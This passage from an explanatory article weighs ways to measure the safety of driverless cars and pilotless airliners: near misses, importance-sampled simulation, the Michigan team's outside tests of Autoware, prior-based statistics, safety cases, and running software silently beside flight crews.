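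Machines and people may have different ratios of near misses to crashes. The people in the study had 11 near misses for every crash. A machine that reacts quickly might have 100 near misses and no crash, while another might brake smoothly for years and then drive into something it never detected. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian did not have a long series of similar near misses first. Near misses are therefore most useful for comparing versions of one system in situations that it detects.

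Close calls can also warn of disasters that have not happened yet, if anybody acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB reviewed earlier flight data. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

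California's new rules, which require companies to report hard braking, could provide a similar record for driverless cars. The reports will need to include mileage and the reason for each instance, because a car may brake hard to avoid a child or because its software misidentified a shadow as a child.

### Simulating the rare events

A simulator can cover far more miles than a fleet, but most of them would be uneventful. Researchers therefore use importance sampling, which makes dangerous events happen more often and then corrects for the change. If a car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters and the simulator makes this happen in half of them, each resulting crash counts as 0.0001 / 0.5, or one five-thousandth of a crash. On average, this gives the same estimated crash rate as simulating natural traffic, but with far fewer runs.

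Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this method at the University of Michigan. Their simulation copies a test site with six sets of traffic lights and three roundabouts. To check it, they first ran it with simulated human drivers and no added danger. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real Michigan crash data, and the mix of crash types was also close.

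That check shows that the simulated people crash about as often as real ones, but not that the simulation contains everything that could confuse a machine. The test covered dry weather, daylight and roads with a 30 mph limit. Misplaced cones, an officer's hand signals and a person trapped under the car will not appear in the simulation unless somebody thinks to include them, and no weighting can correct for an event with a simulated probability of zero.

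### Tests by outsiders

The Michigan team used its simulation to show what an independent examiner could do. The team tested Autoware, free driving software that many researchers use, in two ways.

The first was like a driving test, with 14 skills and between 33 and 99 variations of each. Some variations were easy, and the most demanding required braking so hard that fewer than one in 100 human drivers does it in similar situations. Autoware drove each variation three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill. It passed six skills. It collided 79% of the time when a pedestrian or cyclist crossed away from a crosswalk, 71% when an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane and 56% when another vehicle turned left. In the skills it passed, it was mostly more cautious than people.

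The simulated traffic then produced an overall rate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or about one every 330 miles, which is roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed previously unknown faults, including one that made the car stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems like Waymo's, so the result is no evidence that driverless taxis are dangerous. It shows that an outsider can identify a bad system without putting it on public roads. Whether the method can distinguish a good system from an excellent one is unknown. That would be harder because small errors in the simulation would matter more. The team tested a Tesla using Full Self-Driving on only two skills on the real track, and it passed both. The researchers are promoting their own testing programme,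 so another group should repeat the work.

### Starting from a belief

Engineers learn something about a car from design reviews, simulation and track tests before it drives on public roads. Statistical methods that include this knowledge need fewer road miles, but their results may depend more on optimistic beliefs than on the driving data.

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed a cautious version for driverless cars in 2019. An assessor states only how confident they are that the car meets an engineering goal, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. If the car meets the goal, the method assumes that it only just does. If it misses the goal, the method assumes that its death rate is slightly above the human one, which is the hardest case to detect. The miles without a death needed for 95% confidence are then

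n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − g)

θ is the assessor's confidence, p is the human death rate and g is the goal death rate. The table uses RAND's figure for p and an invented goal of p/100.

| Confidence before driving | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts out 95% confident that the system is safe enough needs no test driving, so the method is only as good as the reasons for that confidence. For a sceptic who starts at 10%, it requires more than RAND's 275 million miles.

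Jang ran into the same problem when he estimated claims for cities where Waymo had no record. With a standard starting assumption, the range of plausible claim rates for a new city covered several orders of magnitude. He narrowed the range by choosing a tighter assumption, which was based on his judgement rather than on crash data. He also calculated that it would take data from about twelve cities to show that his method of borrowing evidence from similar cities worked better than simpler methods.

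### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says it prepares one to explain why its cars can drive without a person, and that it checks every new version of its software against set criteria. It later uses its crash statistics to check that process. Unlike mileage, a safety case can cover hazards that have never caused a crash.

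A long operating record can also give false comfort. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. About 40% of the hazards in it had been left "open" and another 30% "unclassified". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

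Waymo's own checks did not prevent cars running its August 2025 software release from passing school buses. Developers could make their safety cases easier to test by publishing predicted rates of crashes and traffic violations before each release, so that outsiders could compare them with the actual rates.

### Software that runs silently

Engineers can also run software beside a human crew without letting it control anything, and record what it would have done. In the early 1980s, Piedmont Airlines carried prototypes of a collision warning system, which tells pilots to climb or descend, on two of its airliners. The system ran for about 900 hours on ordinary passenger flights, and observers watched its display, which the pilots could not see.

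The same approach could measure s, the rescues that a machine would not make. On the NASA figures, a pilotless airliner that avoided every human-error accident could lose no more than about one in 157,000 flights with a malfunction and still be as safe as a crewed one. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 × 157,000, or about 470,000 such flights without a loss. Since crews manage a malfunction on about a fifth of flights, silent software would have to run on about 2.4 million flights, or 24 days of world airline traffic. For fatal accidents alone, the test would take closer to the 57 million flights above.

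Running the software silently on crewed flights is far quicker and safer than a pilotless trial, but if the software would have turned left and the crew turned right, the recording shows only what happened after the right turn. Engineers must simulate the rest of the flight to judge whether the software would have crashed, and the simulation is least reliable when the aircraft has unusual damage. The method also doesn't test how the software handles situations created by its own earlier decisions. Still, a list of the flights where the software would have acted differently from the crew would give researchers a far better sample of rescues than the 14 accidents in the FAA-sponsored review.

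### What nobody measures

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to obtain, such as driverless mileage, which IIHS notes companies do not have to report. The table lists the measurement that would determine each term of the risk balance.

| Term | Cars: what to measure | Does anyone collect it? | Airliners: what to measure | Does anyone collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e: human mistakes the machine would avoid | Crashes per mile for every driverless fleet and for human drivers on the same roads, with separate figures for sober, attentive drivers | Partly. Waymo publishes its mileage, but nobody records miles driven sober and attentive | Crews' errors on ordinary flights, and whether software would have avoided them | Partly. Observers record errors on some flights, but nobody compares them with software |
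| d: deliberate crashes | Crashes that drivers intend, including deaths of other people | Partly. Countries classify driver suicides differently | Deliberate crashes per million flights, including unresolved cases | Partly. Researchers compile lists, but some inquiries never publish a cause |
| s: rescues the machine would not make | Crash rates of the same car on the same streets, with and without a person who can take over | No. Waymo publishes only its driverless miles | Dangerous malfunctions per million flights, and the share that software running silently would lose | No |
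| n: failures only the machine makes | Crashes, blocked ambulances and entries into closed roads per mile, with the number of cars that share each fault | Partly. Regulators receive reports, but comparable human rates are missing | Failures of each automatic function per flight hour when no pilot corrects them, including faults across a fleet | No. Existing records come from aircraft with crews |
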